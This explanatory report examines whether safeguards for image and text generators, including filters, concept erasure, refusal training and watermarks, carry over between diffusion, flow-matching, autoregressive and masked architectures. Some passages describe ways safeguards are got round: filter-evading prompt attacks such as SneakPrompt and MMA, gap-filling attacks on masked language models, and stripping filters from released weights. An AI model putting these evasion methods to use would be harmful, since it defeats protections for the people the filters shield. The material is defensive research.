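# Whether safety interventions transfer across generative architecture families

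## What are the generator families, and where can a safeguard attach?

Generative models are computer programs, trained on large collections of examples, that produce new images or text from a user's prompt. An architecture family is a class of these models that produce output in the same way. Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it step by step. Flow-matching models also start from noise, but predict the direction in which the noisy sample should move to become an image. Autoregressive models produce their output piece by piece in a fixed order. Masked generators start with every piece hidden and fill the pieces in over several rounds, in any order.

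All generator families can produce harmful material, and developers add safeguards to prevent this or to make the output traceable. They designed most of these safeguards for a particular family. *ScaleErasure* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) observes that most methods for removing a concept from an image generator were developed on diffusion models, especially Stable Diffusion. For text, *A2D* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) observes that the usual refusal training assumes a model that writes from left to right. Whether a safeguard transfers to another family depends on which part of the generator it acts on, so it helps to know what each generator computes.

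### Diffusion and flow matching

To train a diffusion model, a developer takes an image x₀, draws random noise ε of the same shape, and mixes the two:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here t is the noise level. As t rises, ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so the mixture xₜ changes from mostly image to mostly noise. The network receives xₜ, t and the prompt c, and outputs an estimate ε̂ of the noise ε. Training reduces the average squared error ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, c)‖². *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) gives the same loss without the prompt.

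To generate an image, the sampler, the routine that repeatedly calls the network, reverses this process, starting from pure noise. At each step, it uses the predicted noise to estimate the clean image, then mixes that estimate with a smaller share of the predicted noise to produce a slightly cleaner state. *OPSD-Erase* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes this procedure for a common deterministic sampler; other samplers add some fresh noise at every step. Most text-to-image generators work on a compressed version of the image, called a latent. For example, *Transition Matching* (Shaul, Singer and colleagues, 2025) compresses a 256 × 256 colour image from nearly 200,000 numbers to a grid of 4,096 and trains its noise-based generators on such grids.

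Flow matching, in its usual form of rectified flow, joins image and noise by a straight line:

xₜ = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε

The sample xₜ moves at a constant rate along a straight line from the image x₀ at t = 0 to pure noise ε at t = 1. The network learns to predict the velocity, v = ε − x₀, by reducing ‖v̂(xₜ, t, c) − (ε − x₀)‖². To generate an image, the sampler starts at t = 1 and steps towards t = 0, each time adding (new t − old t) · v̂ to the current sample. Because the new t is smaller than the old one, each step moves the sample away from noise and towards an image. Stable Diffusion 3 (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*), the FLUX models and Z-Image all work this way.

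Specialists disagree about how much flow matching differs from diffusion. In *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026), Zhang, Zhong and colleagues call flow matching a fundamentally different paradigm, to which earlier erasure methods do not directly apply. The textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) treats noise, clean image and velocity as interchangeable prediction targets, and the choice among them as a matter of implementation and stability.

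A velocity prediction can be converted into a noise prediction, which on the straight path is ε̂ = xₜ + (1 − t) · v̂. Esser and colleagues use a conversion like this to rewrite the velocity loss as a weighted noise loss. For the straight path the weight is 1/(1 − t)², so the same error in the noise is multiplied by 4 at t = 0.5 and by 100 at t = 0.9. Developers can therefore adapt a safeguard written for noise predictions (mainly erasure objectives), but they can't reuse it unchanged. The network now outputs velocity instead of noise, and the converted loss emphasizes different noise levels unless they correct the weights.

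The algebra does not resolve Zhang and colleagues' more practical objection that many diffusion safeguards depend on the layers of one particular network, or on samplers that add noise as they go.

### Tokens, in order or out of order

The other families work on tokens, items from a fixed vocabulary. For text a token is a word or a fragment of one. An autoregressive model breaks the probability of a whole sequence into a product, with one factor for each position:

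p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

At each position, an autoregressive network gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. The sampler turns the logits into probabilities, draws one token and appends it, and never revises earlier tokens. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Vicentino, 2026) places virtually all production language models in this family, including the GPT and Llama series.

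An image has no ready-made tokens, so the developer first trains a visual tokenizer. Its encoder shrinks the image to a grid of vectors. A quantizer then replaces each vector with the index of the nearest entry in a learned codebook, which serves as the token, and a decoder turns the grid of indices back into an image. *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (Tian, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses a codebook of 4,096 entries and shrinks each side sixteenfold, so a 256 × 256 image becomes a 16 × 16 grid of tokens. In *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation* (Jovanović, Labiad and colleagues, 2025), decoding generated tokens into an image and encoding that image again changed about a third of the tokens, compared with half a percent for text.

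Once an image is a grid of tokens, a generator can write it out like a sentence, usually row by row. DeepSeek's Janus Pro is an autoregressive generator of images as well as text. Tian and colleagues changed the unit of prediction. Their next-scale model predicts a whole token map at a time, starting from a single token and moving to finer and finer grids:

p(r₁, …, rₖ) = p(r₁) · p(r₂ | r₁) · … · p(rₖ | r₁, …, rₖ₋₁)

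The sampler draws all the tokens within one map in parallel. The decoder then looks up the codebook vectors for every map, enlarges each map to full size, adds the maps together and decodes the sum once to make the picture (*Next-Dense-Stride Prediction for Multimodal Autoregressive Visual Modeling*, 2026). Each finer map thus corrects the sum of the coarser ones. According to *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (2026), the later maps supply the local evidence that makes a concept recognizable, such as the details of a face. The early maps hold the layout, and they have so few tokens that each token has to encode several things at once. Infinity extends the method to text prompts and, for each token, replaces Tian and colleagues' single choice from the codebook with a string of yes-or-no bits that have separate logits.

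Masked generators give up the fixed order. In training, the developer picks a masking rate λ at random between 0 and 1 and hides each token with that probability. The network then guesses the hidden tokens from the visible ones, on both sides of each gap. With x̃ for the partly hidden sequence, the loss on one example is

−(1/λ) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x̃), summed over the hidden positions i

This loss is cross-entropy, which penalizes giving the right token a low probability. The factor 1/λ keeps lightly and heavily masked examples on the same scale. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), which introduced the text model LLaDA, uses this loss for pre-training. For fine-tuning on conversations, it leaves the user's prompt visible and masks only tokens in the reply.

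To generate, the sampler starts with every position masked. The network predicts all the positions at once, and the sampler fixes the highest-confidence tokens in place and leaves the rest masked for the next round. *MaskGIT* (2022) introduced this loop for images and illustrates it with eight rounds. The text-to-image model in *Muse* (2023) fills 256 tokens in 24 steps, about eleven tokens per step, where a next-token model would need 256 steps. LLaDA runs the same loop on text. At each step it predicts the full sequence and then masks the least confident tokens again, according to *Watermarking Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025). People call text generators of this kind masked diffusion language models, although they involve no Gaussian noise. Dream is another, and newer diffusion-based text systems include DiffusionGemma and Mercury 3.

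The operator of a masked model can change the generation order at run time: left to right, random, or most confident first. Vicentino's small experiment illustrates the effect. He trained one autoregressive and one masked model on the same 50 million tokens of children's stories and drew a thousand samples from each. The word "Once" began 99.8% of the autoregressive samples, while 93.4% of the masked samples began with a five-word sequence that no other sample shared, and some began in the middle of a scene. Some of the gap may come from the sampling settings, since the masked model started at a higher temperature and had a repetition penalty. Still, a masked model need not generate the first few words of a reply first, so a safeguard that depends on that order is unreliable there.

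One example system per family is enough for orientation. Stable Diffusion 1.4 is old but remains a standard test model for image safety. Zheng and colleagues used it in late 2026 alongside the newer Z-Image.

| Family | What the network predicts at each step | Image system | Text system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | the noise in the current sample | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | – |
| Flow matching | the velocity of the current sample | Z-Image | – |
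| Autoregressive, next token | logits for one position | Janus Pro | Llama 3 |
| Autoregressive, next scale | logits for one whole token map | Infinity | – |
| Masked | logits for all hidden positions | Muse | LLaDA |

### The network and the text encoder

A generator's family name specifies its procedure but not its network. Early diffusion models mostly used a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the picture in stages and then enlarges it. Newer image generators mostly use a transformer, in which every position exchanges information with others through attention. Every family in the table now includes generators built on transformers. Tian and colleagues used the GPT-2 transformer almost unchanged. Vicentino adapted his autoregressive transformer for masked generation by adding an input for the noise level and removing the causal mask, the rule that lets a position attend only to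 earlier positions.

The move from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to Stable Diffusion 3 replaced the U-Net with a transformer and, at the same time, replaced noise prediction with the velocity prediction used in flow matching. If a safeguard that edits certain attention layers stops working after that move, the cause may be the new layers rather than flow matching.

The text encoder, which turns the prompt into vectors that the image generator takes in at every step, is also a separate choice. *oboro* (2025), which presents a flow-based image model, tried eleven encoders with the same kind of generator and kept T5, a language model from Google, because its images followed the text best. FLUX, a flow-matching model, also uses T5, together with an encoder called CLIP. Infinity, a next-scale autoregressive model, uses Flan-T5, a fine-tuned version of T5. Models from different families can therefore use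 nearly the same encoder, while two flow-matching models may use quite different ones. Ordinary language models have no separate encoder, since the prompt is the first part of the sequence.

Published labels blur these distinctions. *ConceptAttention* (2025) calls rectified-flow models "diffusion models" and says it does so for convenience. The label "multimodal large language model" is worse because it doesn't specify a generation method. ByteDance's BAGEL has this label. It predicts text token by token but generates images by rectified flow, all inside one transformer (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining*).

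### Classifier-free guidance

A generator that merely takes the prompt into account tends to follow it loosely. Classifier-free guidance strengthens the prompt's influence. At each step the network makes two predictions, one with the prompt c and one with an empty prompt ∅, and the sampler goes beyond the first in the direction away from the second:

guided prediction = g(∅) + s · (g(c) − g(∅)), with s greater than 1

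Here g is the predicted noise in a diffusion model, the velocity in a flow-matching model, and the logits in a token model. Zhang and colleagues give the formula for velocity, and Wang and colleagues give the same formula for logits. Developers occasionally omit the prompt during training so that the empty-prompt prediction is usable. Deng and colleagues drop text with a probability of 0.1.

The step works slightly differently across families. Adding velocities bends a path through a continuous space, while adding logits multiplies probabilities. With s = 3, for example, a token that the prompt makes twice as likely gets eight times its unprompted weight. Many safeguards that act during sampling are variations on this formula with an unsafe concept as one of the inputs, so that the subtraction pushes the output away from that concept.

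### Where a safeguard can attach

A developer can add a safeguard in six places by cleaning the training data, checking or rewriting the prompt, altering the text encoder, editing the generator's weights, intervening in the sampling steps, or inspecting the finished output. *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) sorts existing image safeguards into data filtering, output filtering, guidance during sampling and fine-tuning, and proposes a fifth approach that cleans the prompt. The text encoder counts as a separate place because some methods change it and leave the image network alone. Zheng and colleagues cite one such method, AdvUnlearn, which fine-tunes the encoder against adversarial prompts.

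A filter on data, prompts or outputs can be applied without knowing how the generator works. An edit to the encoder depends on which encoder the developer chose. Changes to weights or sampling steps have to work with what the generator predicts, which may be noise, velocity or logits.

Zheng and colleagues point out that once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the generator without the prompt filter, the output checker or the sampling-time guidance. So the safeguards that transfer most easily between families are mostly the ones an attacker can most easily remove. Cleaning the training data is an exception, because releasing the weights doesn't give the model what it never learned, although further training can.

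Five kinds of safeguard occupy these places.

Filtering blocks material before it reaches the model or after the model produces it. A classifier may remove unsafe examples from the training data, reject a prompt, or withhold a finished image.

Concept erasure changes an image generator so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, such as nudity or a copyrighted character. Wang and colleagues distinguish methods that retrain the weights, methods that compute new weights by formula, and methods that leave the weights unchanged and intervene during sampling. The counterpart for language models is unlearning, which aims to stop a model from reproducing chosen knowledge.

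Refusal training fine-tunes a language model on harmful requests paired with refusals, so that the model declines similar requests later. The training changes the model's weights, but its effect appears in the tokens of the reply, and the order in which the model generates those tokens can matter a great deal.

Steering adds a direction, the steering vector, to a model's internal activations while it generates. Researchers usually find the direction by comparing activations on paired inputs. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) learns a safety direction in one model from safe and unsafe versions of the same prompts, then applies it in another model.

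Watermarking leaves a hidden mark in a model's output so that a detector can recognize it later, but it does not prevent harmful output. A post-hoc watermark alters the finished image or text, while a generation-time watermark alters the choices the model makes as it generates. In the green-list scheme, which Jovanović and colleagues adapt from text to image tokens, a secret key determines which part of the vocabulary is green at each step, and the sampler raises the logits of those tokens. The detector then checks whether the output contains more green tokens than chance would explain.

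### Degrees of transfer and a fair test

A safeguard can transfer from one generator family to another in three ways. In direct reuse, the safeguard works unchanged. In adaptation, the idea carries over but somebody has to rewrite the objective, as when a loss on predicted noise becomes a loss on velocity. In redesign, only the goal stays the same. For example, some diffusion watermarks hide a pattern in the starting noise and look for it by running the generator backwards. A left-to-right language model has no starting noise, so its watermark needs a different carrier.

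These terms describe how much work it takes to move a safeguard to another generator, not how well the safeguard works afterward. The benchmark *AtelierEval* (2026), which scores people and language models as writers of image prompts, is a simple case of direct reuse. It ran one GPT-5.2 check on every prompt and another on every image, whichever generator made the image. The checks could be run with every generator, but the image check flagged nothing, so this does not show whether it would catch unsafe images equally well from each one.

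Effectiveness is also where comparisons between families most often go wrong. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave 1,184 unsafe prompts to two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and to five multimodal language models that make images. On the long, detailed prompts, an average of 28% of the images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large were unsafe, compared with 61% for Janus Pro. They conclude that the multimodal models are riskier, which may well be true of these particular products.

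This result does not show an effect of generation method. In a follow-up on 50 prompts, Leng and colleagues found that 80% of the images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large were damaged, appearing as garbled pixels or as pictures of the words themselves, and the safety classifier passed nearly all of these as safe. Harmless rewrites of the same prompts produced damaged images 75.5% of the time. The model looked safer because it often failed to depict what the prompt described. Leng and colleagues also classify Stable Diffusion 3.5 as a diffusion model, while *SenseFlow* (2025) correctly lists it as a flow-matching model. BAGEL, one of the five models in the other group, also generates images by rectified flow, but only 4.5% of its images were damaged. Since the two models share a generation method but have very different damage rates, the cause must be something else, most likely how they process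 the prompt or what they were trained on.

Other studies have better designs, though they compare quality and training rather than safeguards. Shaul and colleagues trained flow-matching, autoregressive and masked image generators on the same 1.7-billion-parameter transformer, with the same 350 million captioned images and the same text encoder. On a standard score for how well an image matches its prompt, the flow model got 26.0, the autoregressive model 26.7 and the masked model 26.8. On a second benchmark, which checks objects, colours and positions, the flow model beat both. These results show no sign of the large gap in comprehension that Leng and colleagues saw. The image representation still varied, since token models need a visual tokenizer and the flow model used a continuous latent.

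Esser and colleagues compared 61 ways of training diffusion and flow models, holding the network, data, optimizer and samplers fixed. Plain rectified flow ranked well below classic noise prediction, but a version trained more on the middle noise levels ranked above it. Since a detail of the training recipe can reverse the order of the two families, researchers who ignore such details when testing safeguards could easily attribute differences to the family that are due to the recipe.

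For text, Vicentino fixed the data, number of training steps, depth and width, but his masked model still had 31.6% more parameters than the autoregressive one. He attributes the gap to the requirements of the masked design, and he ran only one random seed. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) likewise matches layers, attention heads and width between masked and autoregressive models. Some differences will always remain, because the attention mask and training objective are part of what makes a model masked or autoregressive. It is sensible to hold constant everything that the model family doesn't determine and to report the remaining differences.

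A fair test of transfer would compare generators with the same network, size, training data and text encoder, and where possible the same tokenizer. It would give the safeguard the same tuning effort on each generator, and use the same harmful prompts and the same judge of the outputs. Attacks are harder to equalize. Jeung and colleagues describe attacks on masked language models that place harmful text around the gaps and let the model fill them in. These attacks have no exact equivalent in a model that writes from left to right, so the test also needs attacks suited to each family.

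The last requirement is a baseline for each generator without the safeguard, and a check that the generator still does ordinary work properly with it. Suppose a method lowers the attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that yield unsafe output, from 60% to 20% on one generator and from 25% to 20% on another. Both end at 20%, but the method lowered the rate far more on the first. If the second generator now produces garbled pictures, the method may have done nothing useful there.

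## Do filters on data, prompts and outputs carry over?

Filters should be the easiest safeguards to move from one generator family to another. They operate on text or images, not on the generator's predicted noise, velocity or logits, so a developer who replaces the generator can keep them.

The filters will still run with a new generator, but how much they catch depends on the prompts and pictures they receive, and the new generator can change both. An English-only prompt filter is no longer adequate if the new generator can follow Chinese prompts and the old one couldn't. An image filter that looks for nudity and violence is little use against a weapon diagram with legible labels. Some filters also check output before it is finished, and unfinished output looks different in each architecture family.

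### OpenAI's move from diffusion to autoregression

In March 2025 OpenAI replaced DALL·E as ChatGPT's default image generator with 4o image generation, which is part of the language model GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes DALL·E as a diffusion model and its replacement as autoregressive. The replacement may not be purely autoregressive. One hint, though not confirmation, is a whiteboard diagram in a sample picture from OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), in which a transformer passes tokens to a diffusion stage that produces the pixels. The newsletter Interconnects described a similar arrangement as the best guess from outside OpenAI.

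For the new generator, OpenAI drew on its existing safety infrastructure and its experience with DALL·E and the video generator Sora. It does not say which classifiers it reused unchanged. The chat model can decline to call the image generator. If it calls the generator, text and image classifiers can still block the request. After generation, the picture is checked by classifiers for child sexual abuse material and by a monitoring model trained to reason about OpenAI's content policies. Users who appear to be under 18 get stricter versions of these checks.

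OpenAI named three capabilities as sources of new risk: transforming uploaded pictures, photorealism, and following detailed instructions, including those to draw text and diagrams. It attributes them to the "fundamental difference" between the two designs. But none of the three requires generating tokens in a fixed order, and diffusion models can edit photographs too. The capabilities more likely arise because the new generator shares a network with a language model that can read both the conversation and the uploaded pictures.

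OpenAI added safeguards to address these capabilities. To control edits of photographs, it adapted a classifier it had used for Sora. The new classifier sorts uploaded pictures into those with no photorealistic person, a photorealistic adult or a photorealistic child. On a test set of nearly 4,000 images, it found 97% of the photorealistic children, and 80% of the pictures it placed in that category belonged there. OpenAI had tuned it to treat borderline cases as children. At launch the company barred all edits of photorealistic children. It also added a refusal for requests for images in the style of a living artist. It loosened its rules on public figures. With DALL·E it had tried to prevent any picture of them, but now it allowed pictures of adult public figures, subject to its other policies and an opt-out.

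To test the whole system, OpenAI built an automated evaluation from thousands of conversations by outside red teamers, people who try to break a system's safeguards. With only the prompt and output blocks switched on, the system avoided unsafe output in 95.5% of cases and accepted 94.1% of permissible requests. Adding the chat model's refusals raised safety to 97.1% but lowered acceptance to 85.6%. On prompts meant to resemble everyday use, the refusals raised safety only from 92.9% to 93.2% and lowered acceptance only from 99.6% to 99.3%.

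So the filters worked on an autoregressive generator, but it is unknown whether they worked as well as they had on DALL·E, because OpenAI gives comparison figures for DALL·E 3 only on bias. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* reported that OpenAI would retire DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 on 12 May 2026, so outsiders can no longer easily make the comparison themselves.

### Images 2.0 and 2.5

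OpenAI kept these kinds of filter in its later image generators but stopped disclosing how the generators work. OpenAI's April *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a safety stack built on the same foundations as that of version 1.5, but does not name a generation method. The Next Web reported that OpenAI declined to say whether the model was diffusion, autoregressive or a hybrid. According to Neurohive's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, the research lead Boyuan Chen said the architecture had been "revamped from scratch" but would not say more. OpenAI's September *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) does not name a generation method either. OpenAI has therefore kept the filters through at least one substantial redesign, but nobody outside the company can tell whether that redesign changed the generator's family.

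The Images 2.0 evaluation is still useful because OpenAI measured each filter separately. It wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, had a model grade the results, and counted how many of the bad pictures each filter would have caught. It did this for the ordinary "instant" mode and for a "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons and can search the web before drawing.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
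|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Of these, caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Of these, caught by either | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed, as a share of all pictures | 0.9% | 0.8% |

The two modes end up about equally safe, but the filters catch a smaller share of the unsafe pictures in thinking mode. OpenAI explains that it trained the thinking model to turn harmful requests into safe ones, so fewer unsafe pictures reach the filters. Those that do are probably harder cases, where neither the prompt nor the picture is obviously harmful. If so, an unchanged filter's catch rate can fall merely because the model has become safer. A developer who compares catch rates before and after changing generators could wrongly conclude that the filter failed to transfer.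 The share of all test prompts that end in an unsafe picture is a better measure.

Images 2.0 also needed a new filtering policy. OpenAI asked the model for pictures, such as infographics, that might help a novice make biotoxins, and a bioweapons expert judged a few of the results accurate enough to be potentially useful. The company therefore wrote an image version of its existing biological-risk policy for text and applied it to every input and output. It tested the monitor on 772 such pictures and reports accuracy comparable to its text filters. The monitor could already read pictures, but its policy had to change because the generator had become good at producing dense, correct text.

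For Images 2.5, OpenAI added a combined check of the prompt and any uploaded picture, since a harmless photograph and a harmless-sounding instruction can together produce a malicious edit. Across the test prompts, unsafe pictures reached the user 1.09% of the time with the new Sunburst model, 1.41% with the faster Flare model and 1.64% with Images 2.0. None of these differences was statistically significant. The Images 2.0 figure is also higher than the 0.9% in that model's own system card, so comparisons make sense only within one card.

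Removing or weakening the filters would matter most for sexual content. On sexual prompts, the safety stack blocked 89.1% of Sunburst's attempts, and only 10.4% ended in a safe picture. On hateful prompts, it blocked 11.9%, and 87.7% ended in a safe picture. Requests about wrongdoing got past the safety stack most often, at 2.86%. OpenAI has since launched a further version, in November, according to its *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

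### Seven open models, with and without a filter

Outside researchers can run openly available generators with the filters on or off, which OpenAI's products do not allow. Leng and colleagues, who compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 with five multimodal language models (see the previous section), tested both settings. They switched off all external safety mechanisms and generated ten pictures per prompt on each of the seven models, 82,880 in all. The prompts came from a gallery of Stable Diffusion images, the message board 4chan, an existing safety benchmark, and a short template filled with unsafe phrases. They also wrote a longer, more descriptive version of each template prompt.

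Leng and colleagues needed an automatic judge, and the comparison they used to choose one is also a small test of output filters. Two people labelled 400 of the generated pictures. OpenAI's Moderation API agreed with them on 89.2%, a research classifier called Unsafe Diffusion on 73.5%, and the safety checker made for Stable Diffusion on 59.0%. They do not break these figures down by generator, so the old checker's poor result may reflect its age or narrow scope rather than difficulty with pictures from unfamiliar generators.

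In an appendix, they placed a separate NSFW detector between the generators and the judge as an output filter. They counted every image it blocked as safe and had the Moderation API judge the rest. This is close to a direct test of whether one filter works equally well on different generators. The table lists the cases where they report the average unsafe share both without and with the filter, and the last column gives the relative reduction.

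| Generator | Image generation | Prompts | Unsafe, no filter | Unsafe, with filter | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Flow matching | long | 28.0% | 19.0% | 32% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | Flow matching | long | 20.0% | 15.0% | 25% |
| Janus Pro | Autoregressive | long | 61.3% | 44.3% | 28% |
| TokenFlow | Autoregressive | long | 30.0% | 30.0% | 0% |
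| BAGEL | Flow matching | short | 47.3% | 26.7% | 44% |

The filter did about as much for Janus Pro, in relative terms, as for the two Stable Diffusion models, but it did nothing for TokenFlow, another autoregressive model. This may be because the detector mainly recognizes sexual content, and Leng and colleagues mention elsewhere that TokenFlow cannot produce explicit imagery. The detector would then find nothing in TokenFlow's pictures, while the judge would still flag any violence or hatred in them. The filter's usefulness varied with the kind of harm in the picture, not with how the generator made it.

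A filter that removes a similar proportion of unsafe pictures from every model still leaves more of them where there were more to begin with. Leng and colleagues observe that the language models remained less safe than the diffusion models even with the filter on. This holds for most of their figures, but on the short template prompts, BAGEL's unsafe rate with the filter on was 26.7%, slightly below Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's 27.7%.

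The choice of output classifier also affects which generators rank as more dangerous. Leng and colleagues repeated the scoring with Unsafe Diffusion in place of the Moderation API and described the pattern as consistent with the first. But Janus, an earlier and smaller relative of Janus Pro, had often been among the worst under the Moderation API, and on the long prompts it now scored 31.3%, below both Stable Diffusion models (38.3% and 33.7%) and the flow-matching model FLUX.1-schnell (35.0%). A developer who tests a new generator with only one classifier may therefore get a result that reflects the classifier more than the generator.

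### Comprehension or generation method?

Leng and colleagues attribute much of the gap to comprehension, because the judge passed the many garbled pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large as safe. A rough correction is to count only the intact pictures. On the 4chan prompts, with the filter on, 2.7% of this model's pictures were unsafe. If 80% of its pictures were damaged, as in the follow-up test on 50 of those prompts, about 13.5% of the intact ones were unsafe. The same arithmetic gives about 15% for BAGEL and Janus and 10% for Janus Pro and TokenFlow, so Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large is in the middle of the language models' range. Some differences remain. The Turbo version rises only from 1.4% to about 4%, and the language model VILA-U stays at 37%. The correction is probably too large, since Leng and colleagues chose the 50 prompts for their complex language.

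Their results with Chinese prompts support the same conclusion. They translated the long prompts into Chinese, had bilingual experts correct the translations, and ran all seven models again. Both Stable Diffusion models scored zero on every prompt because they produced damaged or unrelated pictures. Janus scored 18.3% and VILA-U 24.3%. A flow-matching generator with a text encoder trained on Chinese might well have scores similar to these two. Indirect language had a similar effect. For a crude slang phrase about a filthy place, Stable Diffusion mostly drew the words themselves, while Janus and VILA-U drew filthy, run-down surroundings.

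Leng and colleagues also tested whether the language models make prompts more toxic by elaborating on them internally. They asked three of the models to rewrite the long prompts and measured the toxicity of the rewrites. Toxicity fell from an average of 0.368 to between 0.117 and 0.247, so they rejected this explanation.

The study compares generators that have a separate text encoder with generators built into a language model. It cannot isolate the effect of generation method, because Stable Diffusion 3.5, in the first group, and BAGEL, in the second, both generate pictures by flow matching. The only true diffusion model in the study is DALL·E 2, which appears in an appendix. Its very low scores mean little because OpenAI's filters rejected many requests before any picture was generated.

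For prompt filters, the text encoder or language model that interprets the prompt matters more than the generator's architecture family. A generator that can follow slang, metaphor and several languages can act on harmful requests that a keyword list misses. The filter has to cover everything the generator can follow, so a developer should test it again whenever the text encoder or language model changes, even if the generator still predicts velocity as before.

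### Detecting synthetic pictures

An ordinary output filter examines what a picture shows, while a synthetic-image detector is meant to determine whether a machine made it, usually from faint traces the generator leaves in the pixels. Because those traces come from the generator, this kind of filter ought to be the most sensitive to a change in the generator's design. Watermark detectors instead look for a mark the developer put there on purpose.

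Leng and colleagues generated 14,000 pictures from harmless captions and tested four detectors of AI-generated images on them, two commercial and two from research groups. All four were generally less accurate on pictures from the language models. AIorNot-SigLIP2, one of the research detectors, had the largest gap. On one of the two caption sets, it recognized more than 81% of the pictures from each Stable Diffusion model as fake, but only 60.0% of those from VILA-U and 47.8% of those from Janus.

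Retraining closed most of the gap. Leng and colleagues trained the other research detector, DE-FAKE, from scratch on 21,000 real pictures and 21,000 generated ones, divided equally among the seven generators. Its accuracy then exceeded 90% on every generator. Fine-tuning the existing detector on 2,800 pictures also helped, by up to 20%. So the detectors had failed mainly because they had been trained on too few pictures of the new kind. Buyers of a commercial detector can't retrain or fine-tune it, because they have no access to its model.

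When Leng and colleagues trained DE-FAKE on fake pictures from Janus alone, it became nearly perfect on Janus but did poorly on the other generators, including the other language models. If each family had its own signature, training on Janus should have helped at least with Janus Pro and VILA-U. The detector seems to have learned features specific to Janus, so training it on one model from each family would probably not be enough.

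Leng and colleagues had GPT-4o add more and more detail from the real photographs to the captions. As the prompts grew, even the well-trained detector's accuracy fell from 93.4% to 79.9% on TokenFlow and from 98.2% to 87.7% on VILA-U, though it stayed near 99.7% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. They conclude that generators that follow detailed descriptions well produce more realistic pictures. If that is right, a detector's accuracy on short test captions overstates its accuracy on images that a careful forger makes with detailed prompts.

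OpenAI also attaches C2PA metadata, a standard record of where a picture came from, to pictures from all the generators described above. The metadata works the same way however the picture was generated. OpenAI added Google DeepMind's invisible SynthID watermark with Images 2.5.

### Filtering the training data

Developers can filter training data before choosing a generator architecture, and the same filtered set of captioned images can train either a diffusion model or a next-token model. OpenAI reports that it used safety classifiers to prevent or reduce harmful and sensitive material, including sexual content involving minors, in the training data for Images 2.5. It also reports using separate filters to reduce personal information.

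There is much less evidence that filtering the data works *equally well* across families. OpenAI does not report what Images 2.5 would have produced without filtering, nor does it compare two kinds of generator trained on the same filtered data. TokenFlow's inability to draw explicit pictures might result from clean training data, but Leng and colleagues do not trace its cause.

Filtering images out of the training data may work less well for some generators. A generator inside a language model is also trained on text, so it may have learned from written descriptions what a missing kind of picture should contain, though it may not be able to draw it. If a generator accepts uploads, the user has a more obvious way around the filter, which is to supply the missing material. Both differences depend on what the model can read, not on whether it predicts noise, velocity or tokens.

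Researchers could measure the effect of filtering in each family by repeating the matched training runs of Shaul and colleagues with one category of picture removed, then asking each model for that category. Fine-tuning each model on a few of the removed pictures would also show how quickly it regains the ability to generate them.

### Checking output before it is finished

All the output filters described so far check only the finished picture. Checking earlier can save computing time and makes it possible to repair a picture instead of refusing it, but the filter then has to work with whatever the generator has produced by that point.

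*GuardPaint* (Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) does this for diffusion and flow-matching models. At chosen steps, it decodes the current latent into a visible picture and passes it to an auditor, a small image classifier that detects nudity and violence. If the auditor finds a problem, it marks the region, and an inpainting model, which redraws part of a picture, generates five replacements for it. The auditor scores each replacement, and the system accepts the best one only if it is safer than the original and still good enough in quality and fidelity to the prompt. Generation then continues from the repaired picture.

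The auditor is easy to reuse. Dhoot and colleagues attached it to five generators without changing the generators' weights. They give it the noise level along with the image so that it can assess blurry early images and clear late ones differently. But they found that recognizable shapes appear only after 70–80% of the steps, and they recommend auditing only the last two steps.

Putting the repaired picture back requires a different method for each family. For the older diffusion models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, Dhoot and colleagues adjust the empty-prompt input of classifier-free guidance at each step until the generator reproduces the repair. They found that this method could not be applied to the flow-matching models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev. For these, they encode the repaired picture as a clean latent and mix in noise along the straight path of rectified flow to match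 the current time t. Near the end of generation, when t is below 0.25, they skip the noise and blend in the clean latent directly. In this report's terms, the auditor can be directly reused, but the repair needs adaptation.

The method lowered the attack success rate on all the generators, but by varying amounts. Against SneakPrompt, an attack that searches for wordings that evade filters, the rate fell from 7.00% to 1.79% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but only from 8.25% to 6.99% on FLUX, a flow-matching model. Against MMA, which also alters a prompt's wording, the drop was larger on FLUX (4.25% to 2.44%) than on SDXL (5.25% to 3.92%). On flow-matching models, early repairs sometimes failed because the generator partly overwrote them and left a blurred patch. Each audited step with repairs took about 20 seconds on FLUX, compared with 7 or 8 on the older models.

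It is hard to attribute the weaker results to flow matching, for two reasons. The inpainting model is always a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, so its repairs suit that generator best. Dhoot and colleagues also took the success rates without their defence from an existing benchmark instead of remeasuring them, so part of each difference may come from the test conditions.

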